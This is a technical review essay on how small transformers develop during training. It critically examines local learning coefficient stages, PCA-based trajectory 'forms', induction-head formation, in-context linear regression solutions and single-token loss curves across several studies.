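The LLC describes how quickly the set of low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss gets closer to the minimum. Suppose a model has one parameter w, with its best value at 0. If the loss rises as w², the values with a loss within ε of the minimum form an interval of width 2√ε. If the loss rises as w⁴, the width is 2ε^¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10.

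The LLC is the exponent of ε, so it is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. In a model with many parameters, the volume of the good region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC and m is a second geometric quantity, the multiplicity. If all d parameters behave like the first example, λ is d/2. Hoogland's group therefore reads a rising LLC as a model growing more complex, and a falling one as a model growing simpler.

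Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so they estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they take a series of gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards the start, then measure how far the average loss over those steps exceeds the checkpoint's loss. In the language run, the estimate is this excess multiplied by about 21.7, so an excess of half a nat gives an LLC of about 11. Each estimate averages 20 of these series, each 200 steps long. They use the same noise and texts for every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

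The method is expensive. Estimating the LLC for all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, against about 6 for training the model. Its theory also applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. The authors get stable estimates if the pull is strong enough, but they describe the reason as an open problem. (Anyone repeating the work will have to guess the strength of the pull, which is 100 in the text and 200 in a table.)

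### Four boundaries

To find boundaries, the group fits a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and marks the steps where its slope is zero or nearly zero. This gives four boundaries and five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main change found | Form reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Predictions from the current token alone | None |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Use of position, common short sequences | None |
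| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads | Step 7,000 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Induction heads, gain from context | None |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 billion | None found | Step 17,700 |

The changes in the fourth column come from measurements that use neither the LLC nor PCA. But the authors looked for changes that would match the stages, so this is not a blind test. A long enough search will find something that changes in any stretch of training. This objection applies least to the induction scores, because Olsson's group had introduced such scores two years earlier.

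The relevant measurement for LM1 is the *bigram score*. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and the score is based on how often each token follows each other token in the training data. It is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions, averaged over 5,000 positions. The score is lowest around step 900, when the model comes closest to predicting from the current token alone. It is then only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

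The model begins to use position after step 900. Setting the positional vectors to zero made almost no difference to the loss up to that step, but made predictions worse afterwards.

In the same stage, the model gets better at predicting common *n-grams*, sequences of n tokens. To find these, the authors split entries in GPT-2's full vocabulary with their own smaller tokenizer. An entry that breaks into three pieces is a common 3-gram. They then divided the model's loss at position n by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. A general improvement lowers both losses, so the ratio rises only if the model improves more on the common sequences. The ratio rose sharply for n = 3 and n = 4 during LM2.

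The copying circuit forms over several stages in this run, so it has no precise starting point. During LM2, some first-layer heads already attend more to the previous token. Among the heads that will later form the circuit, the keys of the second-layer heads also begin to read from directions that the first-layer heads write to. Attention to the previous token then rises in two first-layer heads through LM3 and LM4. During LM4, prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads, and the gain from context grows.

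The paper's written definition of the prefix-matching score probably contains a mistake. In a sequence A, B, …, A, it counts attention from the second A to the first A, whereas an induction head attends from the second A to B. A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token would therefore score well under this definition. But the two heads the paper identifies as induction heads also read from the previous-token heads, and the gain from context appears as their scores rise, so the paper more likely misworded the definition than misidentified the heads.

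Aoyama's formula predicts that induction heads form after about 146 million tokens at this batch and context size, or around step 1,400. In this model, the scores begin to rise about six times later. The formula may not apply here, because the model is much smaller than 50 million parameters, the smallest size the formula covers.

The paper also includes sample texts coloured by how much the logit of each correct token changed during a stage. During LM1, predictions improve for the ends of "te/ll" and "ab/out", where the slash separates tokens. During LM2, they improve for "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on". The sample for LM3 and LM4 together is the opening of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson's group had also used, and predictions improve for later occurrences of "D/urs/ley". The samples illustrate the stages well, but they add little evidence because they were chosen for that purpose.

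### Two forms around the induction stage

Essential dynamics gives two forms, the inferred centres around which the trajectory is supposed to turn, in this run. The first is at step 7,000 (about 0.72 billion tokens), 500 steps after the LLC boundary at step 6,500. The second is at step 17,700 (about 1.81 billion tokens), 700 steps after the LLC boundary at step 17,000.

Neither form falls between 8,500 and 17,000, when the prefix-matching scores rise. The first comes while the previous-token heads are developing, and the second after the induction heads have formed. This agrees with the authors' theory that a form marks a milestone the model reaches at the end of a stage. But someone who has only the trajectory would learn that something happened near 7,000 and again near 17,700, and would need other measurements to learn that the copying circuit formed in between.

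It also differs from what Olsson's group reported for their small models, where the path turns within the window in which induction heads form. The two results need not conflict, because a smooth curve can change direction over a long stretch of training, and the step with the vertex depends on which principal components one plots. But they place the turn at different points in training, so "the trajectory turns when induction heads form" describes both only if "when" includes the periods before and after the heads form.

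The agreement with the LLC has some value as evidence because one method uses the model's outputs on fixed tokens, while the other uses the loss at nearby parameters. However, the comparison was not blind. The trajectory plots are coloured by LLC stage, so anyone looking for vertices on them could see the stage boundaries.

### Reading a form from extreme logits

A form starts out as three coordinates, which have no obvious meaning. To interpret one, the authors convert it back into a list of 10,000 logits, one for each sampled token, and look at the most extreme values. In the notation used earlier, the conversion is

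form = mean + q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + q₃v₃,

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the coordinates of the centre and each v is a principal component with 10,000 weights.

For the form at step 7,000, the extreme tokens occur where a word has ended and the next token begins with a space. For the form at step 17,700, they occur in repeated patterns, where tokens A and B appeared together earlier and A has just appeared again. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the first form as representing word endings and the second as representing induction.

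Both readings are plausible. A model that can complete "L/in/ux" has to detect when the word is finished, and LM2 is the stage in which it learns such sequences. The second form appears just after the induction heads have matured. Still, these readings are weak evidence that either form is a function the model was circling, mainly because the model's own outputs could produce the same list.

In the second form, the centre and the model have the same score on PC2 and differ by 10 on PC1, so they can be far apart only on PC3. By step 17,700 the model already copies, and it presumably gives high logits to tokens that complete a repeated pattern. A point near its outputs will usually share that property, whether or not the trajectory bends around it. A list of the tokens on which the centre and the model differ most would be more informative. If those tokens also completed repeated patterns,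 and the centre had higher logits for them, the form would at least represent more copying than the model had yet learned.

Including or excluding the mean can also change which tokens rank as extreme. Suppose one token has an average logit of 12 over the run and the form adds 1, while another has an average of 4 and the form adds 5. The first token ranks higher with the mean included, at 13 against 9, but the second ranks higher without it, at 5 against 1. The tokens at the top of the first ranking are mostly those that are easy throughout training, while those at the top of the second are tokens on which the form is unusual. The published covariance formula leaves the mean out, so a reader cannot tell from the paper's algebra which ranking is shown.

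Confidence in a prediction also depends on the other tokens' logits, which the recorded vector leaves out, so a high logit alone doesn't show that the model was confident. People also easily find themes in short lists of examples. Word endings are common in any English text and repetition is common in long texts, so these patterns would be meaningful only if they were clearly more common among the extreme tokens than among the other sampled tokens.

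None of the paper's other scores measures word endings, so there is no separate date against which to check the interpretation of the first form. The prefix-matching scores provide such a date for the second form, but they had already revealed the copying circuit without that form.

### No form at 900 or 8,500

The missing form at step 900 is the more surprising of the two. A form is supposed to be a simple function that the model approaches before moving on, and the bigram predictor fits that description well. It is easy to define, and the model gets within 0.3 nats of the bigram predictor's best possible score before moving away. Essential dynamics should therefore detect a form here if it can detect milestones of this kind.

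Several features of the method make it harder to detect a form in LM1. Only 1.8 per cent of evenly spaced checkpoints fall in the first 900 steps, so they have little influence on the mean and the components unless the model moves very far in that time. If the smoothing kernel's width is measured in checkpoints, it is 500 steps at the start, more than half of LM1. The distance to the bigram predictor could also pass through an ordinary minimum, which is not flat enough to meet the definition of a form.

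Smoothing could also explain the gap at step 8,500. On the same assumption, a steadily widening kernel would be about 760 training steps wide at step 7,000 and 810 at step 8,500. Bends less than about two widths apart can merge, and these two are 1,500 steps apart, just under that limit. If the width is measured in training steps instead, the kernel is far too narrow to merge them.

There may also be nothing distinctive about the outputs at step 8,500, in which case finding no form there would be the correct result for a method that analyses only outputs. The LLC could still change, because it depends on the parameters around a checkpoint, which can change in ways that hardly affect predictions.

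The authors analysed no forms later in LM5, which covers 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, so most of the run has no result. Because they found no significant change there with their other measurements, LM5 could have served as a control. Finding forms scattered through it would have suggested that the procedure produces them whether or not the model is learning something new.

### How firm the LLC boundaries are

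The LLC boundaries, used so far as the reference for comparison, also depend on choices. Hoogland and colleagues list four: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a slope that never quite reaches zero, and whether to measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm. Once someone has made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

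The choices matter less for the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 than for the one at step 900. The LLC rises before LM3, falls during it and rises again afterwards, so the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, where the slope must pass through zero on any time scale. At step 900 the curve appears to pause during a rise, and whether a pause counts as a boundary can depend on the tolerance.

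The time scale also affects what counts as a pause. The slope against the logarithm of the step number equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number. If a curve rises at the same rate per step at steps 900 and 17,000, its slope against the logarithm is about 19 times as large at the later step, so a fixed tolerance on that slope is stricter late in training.

The current version of the paper adds runs with other seeds. All five show stages LM1 to LM4, so these stages are unlikely to be accidents of one initialisation. In three of the five, LM5 splits into further stages. The authors draw no conclusions about these late divisions because the estimates are noisy by then. The added runs support the LLC stages but provide no evidence about the forms, because no essential dynamics are reported for these runs.

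Finding the boundaries of LM3 does not explain why the LLC falls during it, and the authors do not know the cause. They suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible and leave the question to further work.

### The one-layer comparison

The group also trained a one-layer model with 3,091,336 parameters, which cannot form the two-layer copying circuit. It develops like the two-layer model up to a point. At step 900 in both models, the bigram score reaches a minimum, the positional vectors begin to matter, and predictions of common n-grams start to improve. The two-layer model's boundary at that step therefore has nothing to do with induction.

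In the one-layer model, step 900 is the second LLC boundary instead of the first. The LLC estimate drops between steps 400 and 900, and a noticeable bump in the loss follows. The authors did not investigate the drop closely, but note that it resembles the one in LM3, which also precedes a bump.

This resemblance shows that neither a falling LLC nor a bump in the loss is a reliable sign that induction heads are about to form, since the one-layer model has both and never forms them. Olsson's one-layer models had no such bump, but this one does, perhaps because of its small vocabulary. The authors suspect that their tokenizer makes the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, since a larger vocabulary would make each bigram rarer.

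The paper reports no essential dynamics for the one-layer model. This is the experiment's most useful missing result, and obtaining it would probably take little compute, because it requires only the outputs of saved checkpoints and not the sampling that the LLC needs. If the one-layer trajectory also had a form near step 7,000, the two-layer model's form there could not be a sign of the copying circuit. If the one-layer trajectory had no form there or at step 17,700, both of the two-layer model's forms would be much more likely to reflect abilities that need a second layer.

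### How the paper changed

After the first version, the work concentrated on the LLC. The same team's ICML paper on a language model, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), describes only LLC-based stages in its abstract.

The current preprint has no section on essential dynamics. Its appendices cover the LLC, the search for boundaries, the development of the two kinds of model, the one-layer model and the training details. The preprint keeps the stages of the language run, with the same dates, because they were originally derived from the LLC. It no longer includes the forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700 or the interpretations based on extreme logits.

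The text gives no reason for the omission. It cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction, but in a review of other people's methods rather than as a comment on the earlier analysis. The authors still use PCA on the language model's positional vectors and get Lissajous curves, which a random walk also produces. Here they check the variances. PC1 accounts for 94.2 per cent of the variance at step 6,400, against about 61 per cent for a random walk, and they conclude that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly curved.

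The claim about the LLC has also become more cautious. The preprint's title says that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, although the paper's discussion leaves a causal connection to future work. The journal version (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) drops the verb from its title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Its abstract describes the result as "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and stagewise development are linked.

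## Regression tasks with known solutions

Hoogland and colleagues also trained small transformers on regression tasks, for which a formula gives the ideal output exactly. A researcher can therefore compare a trajectory with the ideal output instead of relying only on the trajectory's own bends.

### The task and its formulas

The training task is *in-context linear regression*. Behind each training sequence is a list t of D numbers, which also goes by the name "task". The sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of D random numbers and

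y = t · x + noise.

The noise has variance σ² = 0.125. The model receives the pairs in order and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over positions. Because t changes from one sequence to the next, the model has to estimate it from the earlier pairs.

If the tasks come from a standard normal distribution, the best possible estimate is *ridge regression*:

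t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, and Y contains their values. The σ² term shrinks the estimate towards zero, with less effect as the number of examples grows.

A different formula gives the lowest loss if training uses a fixed list of M tasks. It checks how well each task on the list fits the examples, and averages the tasks with weights

w_m = exp(−(sum of squared errors of task m) / 2σ²).

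This predictor is called dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". It is a specialised solution, because it can only predict using tasks from its list or mixtures of them. Ridge is a general solution that also works for new tasks.

Suppose D = 1, the list contains the slopes 2 and −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 1.5. Ridge estimates a slope of 1.5/1.125 = 1.33. The specialised formula gives slope 2 a weight e²⁴ times that of slope −1, so it estimates 2.00. This estimate is almost certainly right if the example came from a task on the list, but if it came from a new task with slope 1.5, the specialised estimate is off by 0.5 and ridge by only 0.17.

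### Four forms in one run

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 51,717 parameters for 500,000 steps, on sequences of eight pairs with D = 4. They drew new tasks throughout, so ridge was the best solution. Their forms and LLC boundaries compare as follows:

| LLC boundary | Form listed beside it | Steps over which the distance to the form is flat | Change in loss during the stage that ends at the boundary |
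|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | −0.32 |
| 40,000 | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | −2.21 |
| 126,000 | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | −0.07 |
| 320,000 | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | −0.05 |

By about step 1,000 the model predicts close to zero for every input, which is the best guess without examples because the tasks average to zero. In the next stage it learns to use the examples. These two stages take 8 per cent of the training steps and account for 94 per cent of the total fall in loss. In the following two stages, predictions keep improving slightly on typical inputs but get worse on inputs much larger than those in training.

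The first form appears 1,500 steps after its boundary, at two and a half times the boundary's step number. The next two appear before their boundaries, at step numbers 14 and 16 per cent lower. The learning rate rose steadily over the first 250,000 steps, so an abrupt change in the training schedule cannot explain these timings.

None of the forms marks the moment when the model learns to use examples. In the paper's finer division of the run, that ability emerges by step 7,500, and predictions late in a sequence stop improving at about step 23,000. No form occurs near either step. The form at step 34,500 comes later, much as the second form in the language run came after the induction heads had developed.

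The paper does not say what any of the regression forms represents, although ridge would be an obvious candidate. Ridge does not correspond to a single point in this PCA space, because most of the outputs included are untrained and have no correct values. Repeating the PCA on only the 8 trained predictions per sequence would give ridge a single point. It would also show whether the first form represents the zero prediction, which the model approaches most closely just after step 1,000. Readers cannot check this from the paper, because it gives coordinates for every form except the first.

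### A substage or a false alarm

The form at step 168,900 comes 42,900 steps after the previous LLC boundary and 151,100 steps before the next one. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it belongs to a substage they missed in their main analysis.

Their evidence is a near-plateau in the LLC curve at step 220,000, which appears when they relax the threshold for flatness. It splits the long fourth stage in two, and the form falls in the first half. Layer normalisation multiplies each dimension of the model's internal vectors by a learned weight, and many of these weights were also falling to zero at this time. This started in the last normalisation layer and spread to earlier ones during the fourth stage. PC1 also reverses near the form, which it would not do in a free random walk.

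But the relaxed threshold also adds candidate boundaries at 7,500, 23,000 and 80,000 steps, doubling the total from four to eight. The paper counts a form as support for a substage if the form's flat stretch lies inside that substage. This is a very weak test, because every step of training lies inside some substage. A flat stretch that ended close to the end of a substage would be stronger evidence, but the fourth form's ends 30,000 steps before the near-plateau, whereas those of the second and third forms end within 1,000 steps of their boundaries. Measures of the loss surface's curvature level off at around 20,000 and 120,000 steps and give no sign of an event near 168,900.

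The weights collapse over a long period, and their collapse could be matched with almost any point in that period, so this evidence is inconclusive.

The fourth form would also be a false alarm if it disappeared when the PCA used only the 8 trained predictions, because it would then describe numbers that don't affect the loss. It would be a false alarm, too, if it were missing from the other training runs. The team trained the model with five random seeds and found that the LLC stages always came in the same order, but it reports forms for only one seed. The fourth form is an unconfirmed candidate until someone runs these checks.

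### Training with few tasks or many

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which Liam Carroll and three colleagues published in January 2025, uses the known solutions directly. The team trained 24 transformers that differed only in M, the number of tasks in the training data. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one model received unlimited new tasks.

Each model had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps on sequences of 16 pairs with D = 8. All models started from the same initial parameters. The task lists were nested, so every list contained the first task. The team used 512 sequences generated from that task as familiar inputs for every model.

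The analysis went like this:

1. Record each model's 16 predictions on the 512 sequences, which gives 8,192 numbers per checkpoint.
2. Stack the 2,203 checkpoints of all 24 models into one matrix with 52,872 rows.
3. Subtract the column means and apply PCA.
4. Calculate what ridge and each dMMSE predictor would output on the same sequences, and project those outputs onto the same axes.

Step 4 comes after the PCA, so the known solutions had no influence on the axes.

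Carroll and colleagues also measured how general a model was by computing its loss on sequences from new tasks. They took the step where this loss was lowest as the point when the model came closest to ridge.

| Tasks in training | Solution at the end | Loss on new tasks | Step of lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Specialised | Lowest almost at the start | 0–40 |
| 6 and 8 | Specialised | Dips partway, then rises | 1,360 and 1,860 |
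| 16–128 | Specialised | Falls towards ridge's loss, then rises | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | In between | Falls, then rises partway | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 or more | Ridge | Falls and stays low | 28,300 or later |

The trajectories fit this pattern. With few tasks, a model's path leads straight to its specialised solution. As the number of tasks grows, the path bends further towards ridge before turning to the specialised solution. Above the threshold, it goes to ridge and stays there. In 2024, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already noticed that general ability rises and then falls. The PCA also shows that predictions on a familiar task change course at the same time.

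PC2 separates the specialised solutions from ridge. Its weights are largest on the third to fifth predictions, where the two kinds of solution differ most. They differ there because the model has seen only two to four examples, which are too few for ridge to determine eight unknown numbers but often enough for the specialised formula to pick the right task from a short list.

### How the PCA holds up

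Carroll and colleagues accept that a turning point in such a plot may be an artefact, for the same reasons as in random walks. They interpret the turn in PC2 only because it coincides with the lowest loss on new tasks, which they measure on different inputs and without PCA. The two quantities are not fully independent, because both come from the same model's outputs, but the shape of a PCA plot cannot produce a minimum in the loss.

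The comparison between models is even stronger evidence. All the closest approaches for 16 to 128 tasks happen in the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate is still rising. The changing learning rate could bend a path, but it could not explain why the model with 128 tasks leaves ridge and the model with 512 stays, since both followed the same schedule from the same starting point.

The team ran several other checks:

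- *Number of inputs.* The curves look much the same with 16 sequences as with 512.
- *Checkpoint spacing.* Logarithmic spacing alone gives similar results to the mixed spacing in the main analysis. Even spacing gives noticeably different curves, perhaps because other changes dominate when late training has more weight.
- *More components.* With four components, the departure from ridge is also visible in the plot of PC2 against PC4, most sharply for 128 tasks.
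- *Other architectures.* Three smaller transformers behaved similarly, although the number of tasks needed to stay at ridge fell slightly with model size.

Two components leave out nearly three quarters of the variance, so functions that are far apart can look close in the plot. The team therefore also measured the distance between each model's predictions and the known solutions without PCA. These distances are more reliable evidence of whether a model came near ridge.

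As the paper stresses, PCA found the contrast between specialised and general solutions without being given the formulas, but the design made this contrast easy to find. Twelve of the 24 models end at specialised solutions and ten at ridge, so the difference between these groups contributes a lot of variance even if no single model changes direction during training. A PCA of one run would not have this between-group variance. The main experiment also used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the dates would vary across seeds.

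### Why a model would leave ridge

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after n samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n,

where λ, the LLC, measures complexity. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can win at first and lose later.

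Suppose, as an invented example, that the specialised solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge and an LLC 20 higher. Ridge is then preferred until n reaches about 20,000. If the loss advantage is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000. The real loss advantage shrinks as the list of tasks gets longer, because the specialised formula then gives nearly the same answers as ridge. This is consistent with models with more tasks departing from ridge later.

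Measurements on the finished models partly support the account. The LLC of specialised models rises with the number of tasks and overtakes that of ridge models at about the point where the detours begin. But it stops rising above 32 tasks. The authors did not expect this and suspect that the models may only partly implement the specialised formula. The sampling used to estimate the LLC was also least settled for the final checkpoints of models with few tasks, which represent the specialised solution.

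The models that never leave ridge are a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts that every model should eventually switch, if only after a very long time, because the specialised solution always has a slightly lower loss. The paper considers limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training as explanations, but reaches no firm conclusion. It also notes that the formula describes Bayesian inference, and that nobody has shown that ordinary training obeys the same rule. These problems don't affect the finding that the models approach ridge and leave it, because that finding rests on measured distances and losses.

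### Stages with dates known in advance

In the experiments above, theory supplies the solutions but not the dates. A simpler model supplies both. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the training equations of a one-layer transformer whose attention has no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Its inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the model learns each direction separately. For a direction with variance s, the learned strength a follows

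da/dt = 2ηPs² · a(1 − a/a∞),

where η is the learning rate, P is the number of tasks and a∞ is the final value. The result is an S-shaped curve. A direction with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them.

Mainali and Teixeira's solution would make a good test for trajectory PCA, which they did not apply. With three directions of variance 4, 2 and 1, the learning times are roughly in the proportion 1 to 4 to 16. Because the directions are perpendicular, the model's outputs would move along three edges of a box, one after another, and turn two corners at times that can be calculated in advance from the equations. A method for finding stages should detect those two corners and no others. Repeating the test with wider smoothing or fewer checkpoints would show how much each change shifts the detected times.

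Ordinary attention-only transformers with one to four layers were studied through their weights instead, using the *effective rank* of the attention matrices, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. In models with at least two layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, while in the one-layer model the rank of the output matrices only rose. The dip is a sign of the transition that does not depend on the shape of a path.

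### What a reference point adds

Curvature describes only the shape of a path. Suppose two runs trace the same V, but a known solution lies 0.2 units beyond the tip of the V in one run and 5 units beyond it in the other. Essential dynamics would give identical circles for both runs. We need the distance to the solution to tell that the first model nearly learned it and the second did not.

Distances need a baseline too, because every path has some point at which it is closest to ridge. If a model starts at (0, 0) and ends at (4, 0), with ridge at (2, 3), a straight path comes within 3 units of ridge. A path through (2, 2) comes within 1 unit, and the 2-unit difference is the evidence of a detour toward ridge. With more tasks, the specialised solution lies closer to ridge, so the straight-path baseline has to be recalculated for each model.

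Carroll's models could also provide the fairest test of forms, because ridge is the kind of quick, imperfect solution that a model is supposed to circle, and its position is known. If the circles fitted to the run with 64 tasks had their common centre near ridge, that would be direct evidence that a form can represent a function the model approaches. The paper fits no circles, so this remains untested.

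Ordinary text seldom offers reference points. The regression formulas depend on the task distribution and the amount of noise, both of which the experimenters chose. Nobody knows the distribution behind English text, so we cannot write down its best predictor, and there are too many imperfect solutions a model might learn during training to list them all.

The bigram predictor is simple enough to write down explicitly. It gives a definite loss on every token in a sample, provided that unseen pairs get some small probability. Researchers could project the vector of these losses into a trajectory plot, as Carroll and colleagues did with ridge regression. The trajectory of Hoogland's language model should pass close to the projected point around step 900. Copying is harder to write down, because one would have to choose how much probability to give a repeated token in each context.

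When a solution has no known formula, a trained model can mark its position instead. The regression model trained on unlimited tasks ended near ridge regression, so its last checkpoint would have roughly marked that solution's position even if ridge had been unknown. For language, a two-layer model trained on contexts too short for induction heads could serve the same purpose. A model trained on normal contexts should stay close to the short-context model's path at first and move away when it begins copying.

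## Loss curves of single tokens and groups of tokens

Researchers can also study ordinary text by looking at the loss curves directly, without projecting them. This preserves changes that a projection onto two or three components could hide, but it leaves 10,000 noisy curves to interpret. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to date changes in the curves and sort the curves into groups.

### What a rare skill adds to the variance

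Suppose a model learns a skill that affects 100 of 10,000 sampled tokens. The losses on those tokens fall by 2 nats, while the losses on the other 9,900 drift down by 0.3.

| | Skill tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 1% | 99% |
| Fall in loss on each token | 2 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the fall in average loss | 0.02 | 0.297 |
| Contribution to squared change, per sampled token | 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 | 0.99 × 0.3² = 0.089 |

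The skill accounts for 6 per cent of the fall in average loss but 31 per cent of the squared change. PCA works with squares, so a few large drops affect it more than they affect the average. The drift still contributes more than twice as much as the skill to the squared change, and its effect on the first component depends on timing.

If both changes happen over the same checkpoints, PC1 combines them and the plot can't separate them. If the drift comes first and the skill second, with one checkpoint before both changes, one between them and one after, PC1 accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, and 82 per cent of its squared weight is on the drifting tokens. The skill then appears mainly on PC2. But each skill token has nearly five times the weight of a drifting token in PC1, so a list of the tokens with the largest weights would reveal the skill even though the curve does not.

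Now suppose the 0.3 nats are jitter, so that each token's loss varies independently by about that much between checkpoints. Over 200 checkpoints, PCA spreads the jitter across 199 components. A skill that the model learns abruptly halfway through then dominates PC1, although the skill accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. The main risk is therefore that a larger change shared by many tokens, such as a language model's general improvement, will hide a rare skill.

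If the skill affects one token in a thousand, its contribution falls to 0.004, or about 4 per cent of the squared change in the version with drift. The average curve of the ten affected tokens would still show the full 2-nat drop.

### Gains that cancel losses

An average over all tokens hides opposite changes, such as those on the "Dursley" and "Potter" tokens. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure this cancellation as

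D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the absolute changes,

where each change is the difference in one token's loss between two checkpoints. If one token improves by 4 nats and another worsens by 4, D is 1. If every token improves, D is 0.

They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared the losses at step t with those at step 2t. At around step 5,000, the average loss begins to fall much more slowly. During this slowdown, D rises from about 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of the change in a token's loss shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.5. Multiplying this average size by 1 − D gives the change in the average loss, which therefore falls from 0.375 to 0.025, or one twentieth of the average size of a single token's change.

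Some of that movement is probably noise, because D is lower when the two checkpoints are further apart. D also doesn't identify which tokens improve, so it can't show when the model learns copying or any other skill. PCA can separate opposite changes, but only for as many patterns as it has components.

### Abrupt and gradual tokens

Much of the interest in single-token curves goes back to *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn discrete skills, called quanta, and that the average loss looks smooth because it combines many small jumps. They first built a toy dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

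For language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Their curves show how loss changes with model size, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), rather than over training checkpoints. On some tokens, the loss drops at one model size. They call these tokens *monogenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss falls at several sizes, which would make them *polygenic*, with several skills contributing to one prediction.

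The evidence for abrupt drops is weak. It comes from only seven model sizes, with one training run each, so noise in the loss can easily look like a drop. The paper notes this problem and suggests averaging over several random seeds. It also acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might explain the gradual curves more simply than many hidden drops.

To find the skills, the team clustered tokens by their gradients instead of their loss curves. A token's gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to improve that prediction, so similar gradients suggest that two predictions use the same part of the network. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and sorted them into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence.

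These clusters don't include copying because the team removed every token that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text. They did this partly because such tokens are very common and partly because early experiments had trouble grouping them. A method for discovering skills should find copying easily, so this trouble counts against the method. The team also tested the clustering on the toy dataset, where they had chosen how common each subtask was. Cluster sizes there fell with rank roughly as a power law with exponent −1.1, but the correct exponent was −1.4.

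### Dating each token

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on each of one million tokens during training. They trained five models of 124 million parameters with different random seeds and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints of each. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's loss and defined the token's *age of acquisition* as the point where the curve has fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum.

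Repeating the training run is a good way to test whether features of a token's loss curve are noise. For a typical token, the curve from a second run is closer to the curve from the first run than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves are. Sudden rises and falls also recur, so the seed and the order of the data can't explain all of them. Effects of the training schedule would recur too, because the runs presumably share one, but they should appear in many tokens at the same step.

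A token's frequency in the training data explains 76 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding five further properties of the token and its context raises this only to 78 per cent. Sorting tokens by age of acquisition therefore mostly sorts them by frequency. A cluster of tokens acquired at the same time could easily contain words that are equally common but require no shared skill to predict.

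Some dates are also wrong, because every loss curve has a minimum, even that of a token the model never learns. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens with very early dates and very improbable continuations. For 96 per cent of them, the model never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent.

They did not test whether copying explains any of the curves. One of their example tokens with large temporary setbacks is the "lane" in a second occurrence of "fastlane", which an induction head should predict. A useful follow-up would check how that loss changes when prefix-matching scores rise.

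Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, use a more explicit model of each curve. They fit

loss(t) ≈ L_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ is the *learning time*. For a token whose loss falls from 6 to 2 nats, Δ is 4 and τ is the step at which the fitted loss passes 4. Δ can be negative, so the fit also covers tokens that get worse.

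In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, many learning times come early and progressively fewer come later. The average of the fitted curves closely follows the real validation loss. When the team aligns the curves by learning time, the drops have nearly the same shape. They conclude that the number of tokens learned at each moment determines how fast the average loss falls.

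The matching shapes are weaker evidence of abrupt learning than they look. If we align many random walks at their steepest falls and average them, the result also has a clear drop in the middle, because of the alignment. A sigmoid fit will also return a learning time for a curve that declines steadily. Running the same fit on random curves with the same amount of noise would show how much of the common shape comes from the alignment.

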